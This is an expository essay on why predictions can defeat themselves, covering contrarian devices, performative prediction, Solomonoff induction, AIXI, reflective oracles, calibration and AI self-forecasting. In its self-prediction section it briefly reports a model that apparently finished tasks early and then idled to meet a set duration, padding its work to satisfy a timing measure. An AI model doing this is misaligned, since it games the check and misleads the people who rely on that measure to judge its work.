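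Palacio-Vera's own model separates "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most people to do, from "trackers", who do the same as everyone else. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If nearly everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction may be possible even when a correct private one is not. For example, if a trusted forecaster announces a bank run, the announcement may cause a run that would not otherwise have happened.

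### Learning to make forecasts that change the outcome

Computer scientists now study these problems as "performative prediction", a framework that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. A forecast is performatively stable if, given the outcomes it leads to, no other forecast would have fit better. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that when forecasts are scored for accuracy, the stable ones are exactly the fixed points.

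With one quantity and a known, continuous reaction function, a fixed point is easy to find. Checking the middle of the range, keeping the half in which f(p) − p changes sign, and repeating this twenty times narrows the range by a factor of about a million. With many quantities, the search can be much harder. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game where no player can gain by changing only their own. Such problems always have a solution, but most computer scientists believe that no fast method finds it in every case. An agent with unlimited time could still find the solution, but extra time would not help it announce a correct prediction to Ismael's box.

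Perdomo's 2025 paper uses a weaker standard for forecasts, which only have to be right on average. In the election where the result jumps from 55% to 45%, a forecaster could toss a coin to decide whether to announce 50% or a tiny fraction more. Over many such elections, half the results would be 55% and half 45%, so the average result would match the average forecast. Perdomo proves that a program can learn forecasts that are right on average, including within many different groups of people, however abruptly those people react, as long as the outcomes stay within fixed bounds. This is an answer to Morgenstern, but it may not satisfy anyone who wants to know who will win, because each of the coin-tosser's forecasts is five points off.

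Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass such tests and still be as inaccurate as possible. Suppose that an event always has exactly the probability that the forecaster announces. Someone who always announces 50% will be right about the probability, and the event will be a coin toss. Someone who announces 100% will also be right about the probability, and will know what is going to happen. Both forecasts are stable, but only the second takes advantage of the forecaster's influence. (Whether a forecaster should be using that influence is another matter.)

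### A determined outcome that nobody can announce

Nothing in Ismael's box is random. In a deterministic world, where the state at one time fixes every later state, Laplace's demon could apparently calculate which light will flash. Yet if the demon gives the box its prediction, the box will make that prediction false. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a physical predictor cannot fully predict its own future. Rummens and Cuypers find his arguments unconvincing. One argument involves asking a computer whether it will later be able to answer a question that Gödel's theorem shows it cannot answer. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better computer could respond to all such questions with an error message, which would be easy to predict.

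Donald MacKay argued from 1960 onwards that an accurate description of Alice's brain may become inaccurate if she believes it, because believing it changes her brain. He concluded that her choice remains "logically indeterminate" until she makes it, even in a deterministic world. Rummens and Cuypers object that MacKay required too much of a true prediction, namely that it stay true whether or not Alice hears it or believes it. They seem to be right. If Alice will order tea only because nobody has told her that she will, it is still true that she will order tea.

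Scriven went further and claimed to have found an "essential unpredictability" in human behaviour. He proposed an experiment in which a predictor announces whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and Scriven turns the other way. He reasoned that each guess has one chance in two of matching what an omniscient psychologist would have predicted. After ten rounds, the chance that no guess has matched is 1 in 1,024, so he concluded that he would almost certainly have defied an omniscient prediction at least once.

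But an omniscient psychologist watching in silence would know each guess before the predictor announced it, would expect Scriven to do the opposite, and would be right all ten times. The experiment shows only that Scriven can defy an announced prediction.

Rummens and Cuypers explain why this is compatible with determinism. Suppose that a predictor facing the box can find no correct announcement and says "red" by default. The box then flashes green. The laws of nature and the earlier state of the world fix both events, and everybody, including the predictor, can foresee them. But the predictor cannot make its announcement match the flash, because matching would be a further condition on events that are already fixed, and nothing guarantees that they will meet it.

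This problem does not arise for an observer outside the universe, and Wolpert's theorems do not apply to one, because the observer's prediction is not an event in the universe. The box also could not work out the observer's prediction and then do the opposite. The observer predicts whatever the box will do, so the box would have to do the opposite of what it actually does, which is impossible.

Scriven also accepted that his choices might be determined, in the sense that somebody could explain them exactly afterwards. Rummens and Cuypers argue that he confused what the facts imply with what a particular predictor can deduce and write down. The facts can imply that the green light will flash even if nobody can truthfully tell the box that it will.

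Ismael looks for a deeper explanation and argues that no being inside the universe could have the knowledge the paradox assumes. An event one second from now can depend on anything happening now within about 300,000 kilometres, the distance light travels in a second. Information from the edge of that region takes a full second to arrive, so nobody can know everything relevant in advance.

This is a good objection to a perfect predictor of everything, but it does not explain the failure with the box. A predictor who knows the wiring and that nobody is about to interfere has all the relevant information. Dorst makes a similar point in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* about theories that blame small measurement errors, since one can build a contrarian device that such errors do not affect. Ismael's other explanation is better. Every route from the facts about the past to the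 flash passes through the prediction itself, so knowing more of those facts cannot help.

Dorst thinks the paradox supports a philosophical theory on which laws of nature are only patterns in everything that ever happens. On this theory, the laws depend partly on what the box does later, which could explain why a predictor cannot know them beforehand. An example with two lights and a switch is weak support for such a general theory, especially as the predictor who says "red" by default may know the laws. Dorst concedes that there may be nothing to explain beyond the logical impossibility, but would still prefer an explanation if there is one.

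Dorst also reports that Victor Gijsbers traces the paradox to Turing's proof about the halting problem. The two proofs have the same structure, and both rely on the fact that "not" has no fixed point. But the comparison can mislead, because an oracle that could solve the halting problem for ordinary programs still couldn't correctly predict the box.

Some philosophers, including MacKay, have used the paradox to defend compatibilism, the view that people can have free will in a deterministic world. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, argues that the paradox gives compatibilism no support. Rummens and Cuypers also deny that this kind of unpredictability amounts to freedom, since a simple machine can defy predictions. And a man who helps his neighbour mend a shed may be acting freely even if somebody correctly predicted that he would help.

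### Sealed predictions

A predictor can predict the box correctly by keeping its real prediction secret from the box. It writes "green" on a slip of paper, seals the slip in an envelope, and tells the box "red". The box then flashes green, as the slip predicted. The envelope's contents don't affect the outcome, so the reaction function f is constant, and a constant function always has a fixed point.

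Sealing the prediction in an envelope also gives a fairer test of whether people are predictable. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) asks how well the laws of physics allow an outside observer to predict a human brain without destroying it. He regards this as an unsolved scientific question. Alice could learn something about it by comparing her actions with predictions that observers had sealed beforehand, but she cannot settle it by doing the opposite of whatever anyone tells her.

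The prediction has to be isolated from the system in a fairly strong sense. Rummens and Cuypers note that every physical prediction has some effect on the world, if only through gravity, and that Popper's ideal of a "one-way membrane" between predictor and predicted is physically impossible. For most purposes this hardly matters, since an astronomer, for example, can ignore the gravitational pull of the calculations on Jupiter.

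With people, the greater danger is that the predictor will act on the prediction. Scriven gives the example of an insurance agent who reads a driver's record and refuses to cover him. Even if the agent never announces a prediction, the driver can infer it from the refusal and may drive more carefully as a result. Scriven recommends that anyone with secret, reliable information about an opponent save it until there is a great deal to gain, because using it may reveal it. Even a perfectly accurate sealed prediction can therefore be of limited use to the predictor.

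### Contrarians that need no announcement

Keeping the prediction secret does not help if the contrarian can work it out. This was the main point of Scriven's paper. His contrarian has the same information as the predictor and enough computing power to draw the same conclusions. If the predictor derives a prediction from that information, the contrarian derives it too and does something else. So the predictor makes either a false prediction or none. Scriven thought this much more serious than the failure of an announced prediction: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not."

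In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven had overlooked how much computation the predictor and the contrarian need. The predictor has to work through what the contrarian will do, including its attempt to copy the predictor's calculation. To copy that calculation, the contrarian has to work through all of it, including the part about the contrarian. Each may need more computation than the other has, in which case they cannot both finish. If only the predictor finishes, the contrarian never learns the prediction, and the prediction can be right. If only the contrarian finishes, the predictor has to guess.

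Suppose the predictor can take a million steps. A contrarian with ten million can run the predictor's whole calculation and then defy the result. But a predictor with a hundred million steps could simulate that contrarian completely, including its failure to finish copying the predictor's larger calculation, and predict it correctly. Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there is a contrarian that defeats it, but Scriven needed a single contrarian that defeats every predictor. Such a contrarian could exist only if it and the predictor could both have enough computation at once, and Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe this.

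Rummens and Cuypers think computing speed doesn't matter. They require the predictor to reveal its prediction by a definite time before the contrarian acts, which gives the contrarian time to do the opposite, however powerful the predictor is. This is right about revealed predictions, but Lewis and Richardson were discussing secret ones. Ismael's box needs almost no computing power because it is given the prediction. A contrarian that isn't told the prediction has to compute it itself.

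To do this, the contrarian needs the predictor's method and data, and enough time to run the method before it acts. The predictor must also not rely on hidden coin tosses, since a copy of the method would not reproduce them. If any of these conditions fails, the contrarian can choose at random instead. Scriven calculates that with two options, copying the predictor raises the chance of defying the prediction from the 50% achieved by random choice to 100%. With ten options, random choice already achieves 90%, so copying adds only 10 percentage points.

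### A contrarian experiment with a single photon

In August 2026, Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026), in *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, turned this kind of contrarian into a design for a laboratory experiment. They start with any predictor that reads the full description of an experiment and always forecasts its result by a deadline. From this they construct an experiment that the predictor gets wrong:

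1. The controller of the experiment contains a copy of the predictor and has access to a complete description of the experiment, including the controller. A theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can obtain its own description in this way.
2. The controller runs the predictor on the description and gets a forecast, 0 or 1.
3. It sets the apparatus to produce the other result.

The apparatus is a Mach–Zehnder interferometer, which splits the path of a single photon in two and brings the paths back together in front of two detectors. A device on one path can shift the phase of the light wave. Ideally, the photon always reaches detector 0 with no shift and detector 1 with a shift of half a wavelength. If the predictor forecasts detector 0, the controller applies the shift.

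In this design, the photon's path must be long enough for the controller to finish before the photon reaches the phase shifter. A predictor that took a microsecond would require roughly 200 metres of optical fibre, though releasing the photon later would presumably be easier. The description of the experiment is at most a fixed amount longer than the predictor's, and for an efficient predictor the total computation grows only as a polynomial in the predictor's length.

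Although the experiment uses a photon, the argument does not depend on quantum mechanics. Wani and colleagues say that the obstacle is self-reference and that a classical computer could in principle do the same. Unlike the halting problem, the experiment also involves no computation that runs forever. The predictor always answers on time, and the experiment always produces a result.

Keeping the forecast secret outside the laboratory would not help a deterministic predictor, because a copy there would produce the same forecast as the copy inside and would also be wrong. Wani and colleagues add that randomness does not help either, because the controller reverses whatever forecast the predictor actually makes during the run. That is true of the copy inside the experiment, but a copy outside that tossed its own fair coin would be right about half the time. A different predictor with more time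 could simulate the controller and forecast the result correctly, although the same construction would produce another experiment to defeat that predictor.

The theorem guarantees that each predictor fails on one specially built experiment, but Wani and colleagues stress that a predictor may still be accurate on nearly all ordinary ones. They are concerned about machines that need worst-case guarantees, such as the controllers that correct errors in quantum computers. To exclude these failures, they propose a "Gödel-safe" design, in which an analysis of the controller's own instructions cannot affect the run it analyses. The controller may still react to sensor measurements and save the analysis for a later run. The error-correction systems they examined already work this way, because they process measurements without reading their own programs. The restriction would become a limitation if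 engineers wanted a controller that could inspect its pending instructions and change them immediately.

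## Universal predictors and the sequences that defeat them

A learner must predict a system from past observations alone, such as a record of wet and dry days. A universal predictor is a method that would learn to predict any sequence a program could produce. No program can do this, because anyone who has its code can write a second program whose output the first never learns to predict.

### Putnam's argument

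Take a predictor that sees a string of 0s and 1s one bit at a time. It guesses that the next bit will be whichever has been commonest so far, with ties going to 0. To defeat it, run it and always write down the opposite of its guess:

| Bits so far | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever. The predictor gets every term of this trivially simple pattern wrong. Always guessing 0 would have been right half the time.

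A cleverer predictor would spot the alternation, but the same recipe then produces a different sequence that defeats that predictor too. The recipe works on any program that always produces a guess, and its output is computable because the recipe is itself a program. Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who had tried to lay down formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents it as a conflict between the requirement that a universal method should eventually pick up every computable pattern and the requirement that it should itself be computable. No method meets both requirements. The recipe also defeats predictors that give probabilities instead of guesses, because it can always write down a bit that the predictor considered no more than 50% likely, so the predictor never becomes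 confident of the right answer.

Every predictor therefore fails on some computable sequence. Still, any computable sequence can be predicted by a program that generates it and outputs the next bit as its prediction.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, apply the diagonal argument to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They number all the models and all the possible questions, and define the true answer to each question to be different from the answer given by the model with the same number. Every model is then wrong at least once, and they conclude that models free of "hallucination", or made-up answers, are mathematically impossible. But they defined these "true" answers to disagree with the models, so the proof doesn't show that a model must be wrong about ordinary facts, such as the capital of France. Their argument from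 the halting problem is better. A model that answers "yes" or "no" to every halting question must be wrong infinitely often, since otherwise somebody could add a finite table of corrections and solve the halting problem. A model that sometimes declines to answer can avoid these errors.

### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that learns every computable pattern but is not itself computable. Its forecast is a weighted average of the forecasts of all the hypotheses that a program can express. Each hypothesis starts with a positive weight of roughly 2^−k, where k is the number of bits it takes to write down, so simpler hypotheses get more weight. After each observation, the predictor multiplies every hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, and rescales the weights.

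If μᵢ(x) is the probability that hypothesis i gives to a whole string x, and wᵢ is its starting weight, then the predictor gives that string the probability

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

No term is negative, so ξ(x) is at least wᵢμᵢ(x) for every i. This limits the predictor's errors. Suppose the bits come from a program with a starting weight of 1/1,024. That program gives probability 1 to each bit that occurs, so ξ(x) never falls below 1/1,024. But whenever the predictor gives the correct next bit a probability of 50% or less, ξ(x) falls by at least half. Ten halvings take it from 1 to 1/1,024, so this can happen at most ten times.

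Sterkenburg gives a more general bound in terms of "log loss", which is −log₂ p when an event happens that the forecaster gave probability p. The total log loss of Solomonoff's method never exceeds that of hypothesis i by more than −log₂ wᵢ. The bound holds for every sequence, including those that no program could generate. That matters because, as the statistician Mark Schervish joked, nature may not be "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". If nature is uncomputable, the method may predict badly, but no program will do much better.

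*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concludes from bounds like these that the predictor performs excellently in general, but nobody can run it. An average over only those hypotheses that always produce a next forecast is uncomputable, because no program can separate them from the ones that get stuck. Leonid Levin's version, from around 1970, includes the ones that get stuck. A program can then approximate ξ(x) from below by running more and more hypotheses for longer and longer. But a forecast of the next bit is one such probability divided by another, and as the estimates of both rise, their ratio can rise or fall. Sterkenburg proves that no program can approximate the forecasts even from below. They are only limit-computable: a program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right value, but nobody can tell in general when an estimate is close.

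Anyone who wants a forecast by tomorrow has to stop the program and use its current estimate. If the rule for stopping is a program, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Sterkenburg infers that being able to approximate the ideal does not make it attainable, which seems right. A halting oracle would make the forecasts computable, but the same diagonal argument would then apply to all predictors that use the oracle.

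The starting weights cause another difficulty because they depend on program length, which varies with the programming language. Solomonoff's supporters usually reply that enough data will overcome any difference in the weights. But according to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the ideal, so anyone using an approximation can't give this reply. Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference for short programs explains why the method works. The proof of the bound needs every hypothesis to have some weight, but it doesn't use simplicity.

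### What AIXI adds

In 2000, Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's predictor, which only observes, to an agent called AIXI that also acts. At each step, AIXI chooses an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are computable environments, again weighted by simplicity. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, taking into account everything it might later learn and do, so it explores when it expects the information to increase that total. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is optimal on average. No agent gets a higher average reward over all these environments with the same weights, though AIXI does not get the highest reward in every one.

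The choice of starting weights matters more for an agent than for a predictor, because a predictor sees the correct bit after each guess, while an agent may never learn the results of actions it never tries. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe "dogmatic" starting weights, which make an agent almost certain that it will get zero reward forever if it departs from some routine. As long as the routine yields a tolerable reward, the agent sticks to it and never finds out that the belief is false.

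### How complex a good predictor must be

No program can learn every computable sequence, so a weaker goal is a program that learns all the fairly simple ones. A sequence's complexity here is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) worked out what such a predictor would take. He allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and counted a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes.

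Putnam's recipe adds only a few lines to the predictor it defeats, so a predictor of 10,000 bits fails on some sequence with a complexity of little more than 10,000 bits. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more. A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, even if a million random bits come first, but it cannot learn the alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, ...

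Predictors that learn every sequence up to complexity n exist, and Legg describes one only slightly longer than n bits. Its code contains a number h, the number of programs of up to n bits that produce output for ever. The predictor runs all those programs until h of them have produced enough bits, then copies one that matches the data so far. Once the data are long enough, its predictions are always right. Someone has to supply h, because no program can compute it for every n. Such a program would make these predictors much shorter than Legg's theorem allows.

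Legg also showed that no fixed set of axioms is enough to prove that the most powerful predictors work. The argument is much like Chaitin's for the limit on proofs about complexity. If axioms that prove only true statements could prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, a short program could find the proof and print the predictor. But any such predictor has a complexity of at least about n, so a short program cannot print it when n is large. Legg put the cut-off at around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language. He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

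That conclusion depends on a very demanding idea of power. Legg also shows that a single short predictor learns every sequence whose nth bit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next bit using the first program whose output matches. By the 300th bit, the sequence's own program may have taken almost 2^300 steps, far too many for any real computer. The sequences that need a complex predictor are slower still, so no computer will ever print much of one. Nobody could run Legg's short predictor either. Predictors that have to answer quickly are much easier to defeat, because a program can compute each guess and output the opposite in hardly more time than the guess takes.

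### What randomising buys

A predictor can protect itself against Putnam's recipe, and against other contrarians that copy its method, by tossing a fair coin. It is then right about half the time on any sequence. The predictor that guesses the most common bit so far has no such guarantee, as its record on 1, 0, 1, 0 shows. But it gets 0, 0, 0, 0 entirely right, while the coin-tosser is still right only about half the time.

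Other random predictors can be right more than half the time on some sequences, but Legg points out that none can do this on every sequence. The recipe can estimate how likely the predictor is to guess 0 or 1 at each step, then write down the less likely bit. A random predictor is therefore right no more than about half the time on its worst sequence.

A predictor can also hedge by applying Solomonoff's averaging to a limited list of programs. If we take 1,000 programs that always give forecasts and weight them equally, the average is computable. By the bound above, its total log loss on any sequence is at most 10 bits more than that of the best program on the list. Putnam's recipe still defeats the average, but it produces a sequence on which all 1,000 programs do little better than guessing at random.

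### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%, on about 20% of the days for which it was 20%, and so on. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a forecaster who updates consistently by Bayes' rule must assign probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. The forecaster can be badly wrong about this. David Oakes proved in 1985 that no deterministic forecasting rule is calibrated on every sequence, and Dawid replied with a simple example. If it rains on exactly the days for which the rule gives a chance of rain below 50%, the rule's forecasts are too low on all of those days and too high on all the others. If the rule is computable, so is this sequence of weather.

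Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated, with as small an error as one likes, against any sequence. Whoever chooses the weather may know the forecaster's method and every past forecast, but must settle each day's weather before the forecaster tosses the coin. (If the weather could respond to the announced forecast, Dawid's example would still work.)

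Foster later published a simpler method, which allows only round forecasts, such as whole percentages from 0% to 100%. The forecaster keeps a running error for each one: how much more or less it has rained on those days than the forecast implied. It cannot have rained too little on the 0% days or too much on the 100% days. In between, there must be either a forecast with no error or two neighbours, say 40% and 41%, with too much rain on the 40% days and too little on the 41% days. In the second case, the forecaster chooses between the two neighbours at random. Rain will worsen the error if the forecast was 40% and reduce it if the forecast was 41%, and a dry day will do the reverse. With the right odds, the two effects almost cancel on average, whether or not it rains.

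Someone can use this method to pass the test without knowing any meteorology, so passing is poor evidence that a forecaster knows anything about the weather.

Calibration doesn't require foreknowledge, because it compares forecasts with averages over many days. Suppose it rains every other day. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. Someone who knew the weather in advance would alternate between 100% and 0%, and would also be calibrated.

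### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails at the same time. Alice wins a dollar if the choices match, and Bob wins it if they differ. If Bob always plays heads, Alice can win every round. If he plays heads at random 60% of the time, she can win 60% of the rounds by always playing heads. But if he tosses a fair coin, she wins half the time on average, whatever she does. Alice can also toss a fair coin to ensure that she wins half the time on average, whatever Bob does.

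Each player can therefore guarantee an even chance of winning, so neither can guarantee more. The payoff a player can guarantee against best play is called the value of the game, and here it is 50 cents a round. Intelligence does not change this value, so a child with a fair coin can hold a superintelligence to an even score on average, as long as the superintelligence cannot predict the coin. The superintelligence could presumably do much better against people who choose "randomly" in their heads.

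Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, consider two players who are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and copies of each other's code. If Alice simulates Bob while Bob simulates Alice, neither simulation ever finishes. The two predictions also could not both be right, because each player would then use its prediction to win the same round, which only one of them can win. Wolpert's theorem about two inference devices rests on a similar conflict. A halting oracle does not solve the problem, because it covers only ordinary programs, and players who consult it are no longer ordinary programs.

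### Agents outside their own hypotheses

AIXI has the same limitation. Its hypotheses include every computable environment, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so they do not include an environment that contains a second AIXI.

Game theorists knew a version of this problem before anyone applied it to AIXI. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who update by Bayes' rule in a repeated game will learn to predict each other if their beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each gives some positive probability to what the others are actually doing. The players then come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who believe their opponents come from that class.

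*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing strategies to each player's hypotheses may not solve the problem. If we add Bob's actual strategy to Alice's hypotheses, her beliefs change, so her best strategy may change to one that Bob has not considered. If we then add that strategy to Bob's hypotheses, his best strategy may change too, leaving Alice's hypotheses incomplete again. A small class of strategies can avoid this problem. Leike and colleagues give the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. If every strategy in the class cooperates until a set round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects for ever, the best responses are also in the class. This is no longer true if the class also includes "tit for tat", which copies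 the opponent's last move.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues proposed an oracle that answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. Each question has the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?" The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is less. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

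This freedom avoids the usual contradiction. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself is more than 50% likely to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is above 1/2, then 1 − q is below 1/2, and the oracle should always have answered "no". If q is below 1/2, it should always have answered "yes". At q = 1/2, the program is exactly 50% likely to output 1, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Allowing probabilities helps because the map from q to 1 − q has a fixed point, while negation has none among definite answers. Fixed-point theorems guarantee that a single oracle can answer consistently for all programs at once.

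A reflective oracle gives the correct probabilities for what the contrarian program will do, but it does not predict the result of a given run. Leike and colleagues proved that it also cannot serve as a general halting oracle. When a program never produces an output, the oracle may answer as if it had, so the answer does not reveal whether the program halts.

In matching pennies, two players who use a reflective oracle to choose the better move each play heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such players always reach a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle.

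Leike and colleagues used these oracles to solve the grain of truth problem for a large class of strategies. The class contains every computable strategy and the best responses of Bayesian players whose hypotheses cover the whole class. They also proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program can approximate them, though with the same drawback as approximating Solomonoff's forecasts.

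Even with a grain of truth, agents that do not know what game they are in can fail to learn. Suppose Alice wins a round when her choice matches Bob's, and Bob wins otherwise. If Alice keeps playing heads, heads, tails while Bob always plays heads, she wins two rounds in three. Alice could win every round by always playing heads, and Bob could win every round by playing tails, tails, heads. But if each starts with a dogmatic belief that any change will bring zero reward forever, neither will try anything else. Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts on it for a while, and then picks again. This makes the agents explore enough that the probability of each playing a nearly best response approaches 1.

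*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game and do not use Thompson sampling. It reports that the 2016 paper had not solved this problem correctly. In repeated matching pennies, the players in the new solution end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability if they care mainly about the current round.

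Meulemans and colleagues extend the theory to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. They prove that a universal predictor's hypotheses can consistently include worlds containing agents that use the same predictor, which offers an alternative to reflective oracles. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it has a reason to cooperate.

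### Foster and Young's theorem

In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young published a theorem that seems to rule out much of this. Suppose we add a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range, to each payoff in a game like matching pennies. Then, with probability 1, rational players neither learn to predict each other nor approach a Nash equilibrium.

As Wyeth and colleagues explain the argument, a rational player chooses randomly between heads and tails only if the two seem exactly equally good. After the random change to the payoffs, an exact tie has probability zero, so both players choose definite moves. If each predicted the other's move and acted on the prediction, both would win the same round, which is impossible. At least one must therefore be predicting badly or failing to act on a good prediction.

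Wyeth and colleagues reply that the theorem does not apply to their players. Their class of games is countable, so it does not allow payoffs to change by arbitrary real amounts. Also, a reflective oracle can treat programs that never finish in different ways, and this flexibility can shift the players' beliefs enough to make heads and tails exactly equal in value.

This answers the mathematical objection, but the exact tie depends on all the players using the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find that assumption hard to justify in the real world, though they speculate that it might hold for members of a common culture. Two rivals who built their predictors separately would have no obvious way to share an oracle, so Foster and Young's theorem may be the better guide to how they would fare.

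## Predicting oneself and vouching for one's own reasoning

An agent that predicts its rivals may also want to predict itself. It can have a complete copy of its own program, forecast its own behaviour imperfectly, and make a forecast come true by deciding to follow it. But it cannot, in general, know what it will decide before it finishes deciding and still be free to decide otherwise.

### Having one's own code

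It may seem that no program could contain its own full text, because the text would have to include a copy of itself, which would include another copy, and so on. An English instruction shows how to avoid this:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys it ends up with the same instruction. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, extends the trick to every task. Let T be any program that takes a text and a question. Kleene showed that there is a program P that, given any question, does exactly what T does when given P's text and the same question. For any program x, let S(x) be the program that runs x with x's text as an extra input. Let D be the program that reads a text x and a question, works out the text of S(x), and gives that text and the question to T. S(D) runs D on D's own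 text, so D works out the text of S(D) and gives it to T with the question. S(D) is therefore the program P.

An agent also has a memory, whose contents change as it runs. Any part of the memory has fewer possible states than the whole, so the agent can't always store a complete record of its memory in one part of it. But if the agent has its code and a record of its inputs, it can work out what it did at any earlier point by running the code again.

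### Forecasting oneself and keeping one's word

A rough forecast of one's own behavior needs only a track record or some general knowledge. Most people can say roughly when they will go to bed, even though they have no complete description of their brains.

Language models are not yet good at predicting their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested 12 models and found almost no correlation (0.04) between how they said they would behave in various situations and what they did. Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking it about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both got one sum right and predicted that misleading text added to the question would not change their answers, but it did in at least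 nine trials out of ten. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) asked models which factual questions their own repeated forecasts would disagree about, and their answers matched the real disagreements less often than a random shuffle would. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, every model overestimated the score its own work would get, by 13 to 40 points on average. Training helps, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that a model trained on data about another model predicted it as well as that model predicted itself. In contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' own explanations were more useful for predicting their behaviour than explanations by other models. None of these failures is logically necessary, so later models may do better.

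An agent can also make a forecast true. If Bob predicts that he will be home by six, he can leave work early to make sure of it, without any insight into his own habits. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) measured both how well models predict the time they will take and how well they keep to a set time. When asked how long a task would take it, GPT-6 Astra was typically wrong by a factor of 2.9. When told how long to work, it typically missed by a factor of only 1.18. In 14 of 158 runs, it appeared to finish early and then sleep to fill the time.

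An agent that always follows its own forecast will be right whatever it forecasts, so being right does not show that it knew anything beforehand. The same applies to someone who predicts the colour flashed by the system that flashes whichever colour is announced.

### Knowing a decision before making it

Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps of computation in which to choose red or white wine. It can also run a forecasting program, F, on its own code.

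1. Suppose that F always finishes within 990 steps and always names the wine that the agent goes on to choose.
2. Suppose also that the agent is free to do otherwise. Here this means that after reading the forecast, it can still follow any simple rule, including "choose the wine that F did not name". Following such a rule takes fewer than ten steps.
3. If the agent follows that rule, it chooses white when F outputs "red" and red when F outputs "white". F is then wrong, although it had the agent's full code, including the rule.
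4. So F cannot both finish in time for the agent to react and be right about every agent that is free in this sense.

This agent contradicts the forecast only if it sees the forecast before its deadline. If F needs 1,200 steps, the agent has to choose without seeing the forecast, and F may well be right. F can also be right if the agent always chooses red or has resolved to choose whatever F names. In that last case, F's output is the agent's own decision, made a little earlier.

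The argument applies only to self-prediction, so others may still be able to predict the agent. Aaronson points out that one agent, Alice, needs only slightly more computing power than another, Bob, to simulate him, although the time hierarchy theorem implies that she cannot always do it with much less. He adds that Alice's predictions of Bob seem to threaten Bob's free will more than Bob's predictions of himself do. This is a good reason not to base an account of free will on the difficulty of predicting oneself.

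Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, uses the heading "Uncomputable self-prediction" for a different claim, which is about how well an agent predicts its surroundings rather than whether it knows what it will do next. Small errors grow exponentially in chaotic systems, so an agent's predictions of them stay accurate only for a limited time. Ganguly claims that no agent can compute this limit for every chaotic environment.

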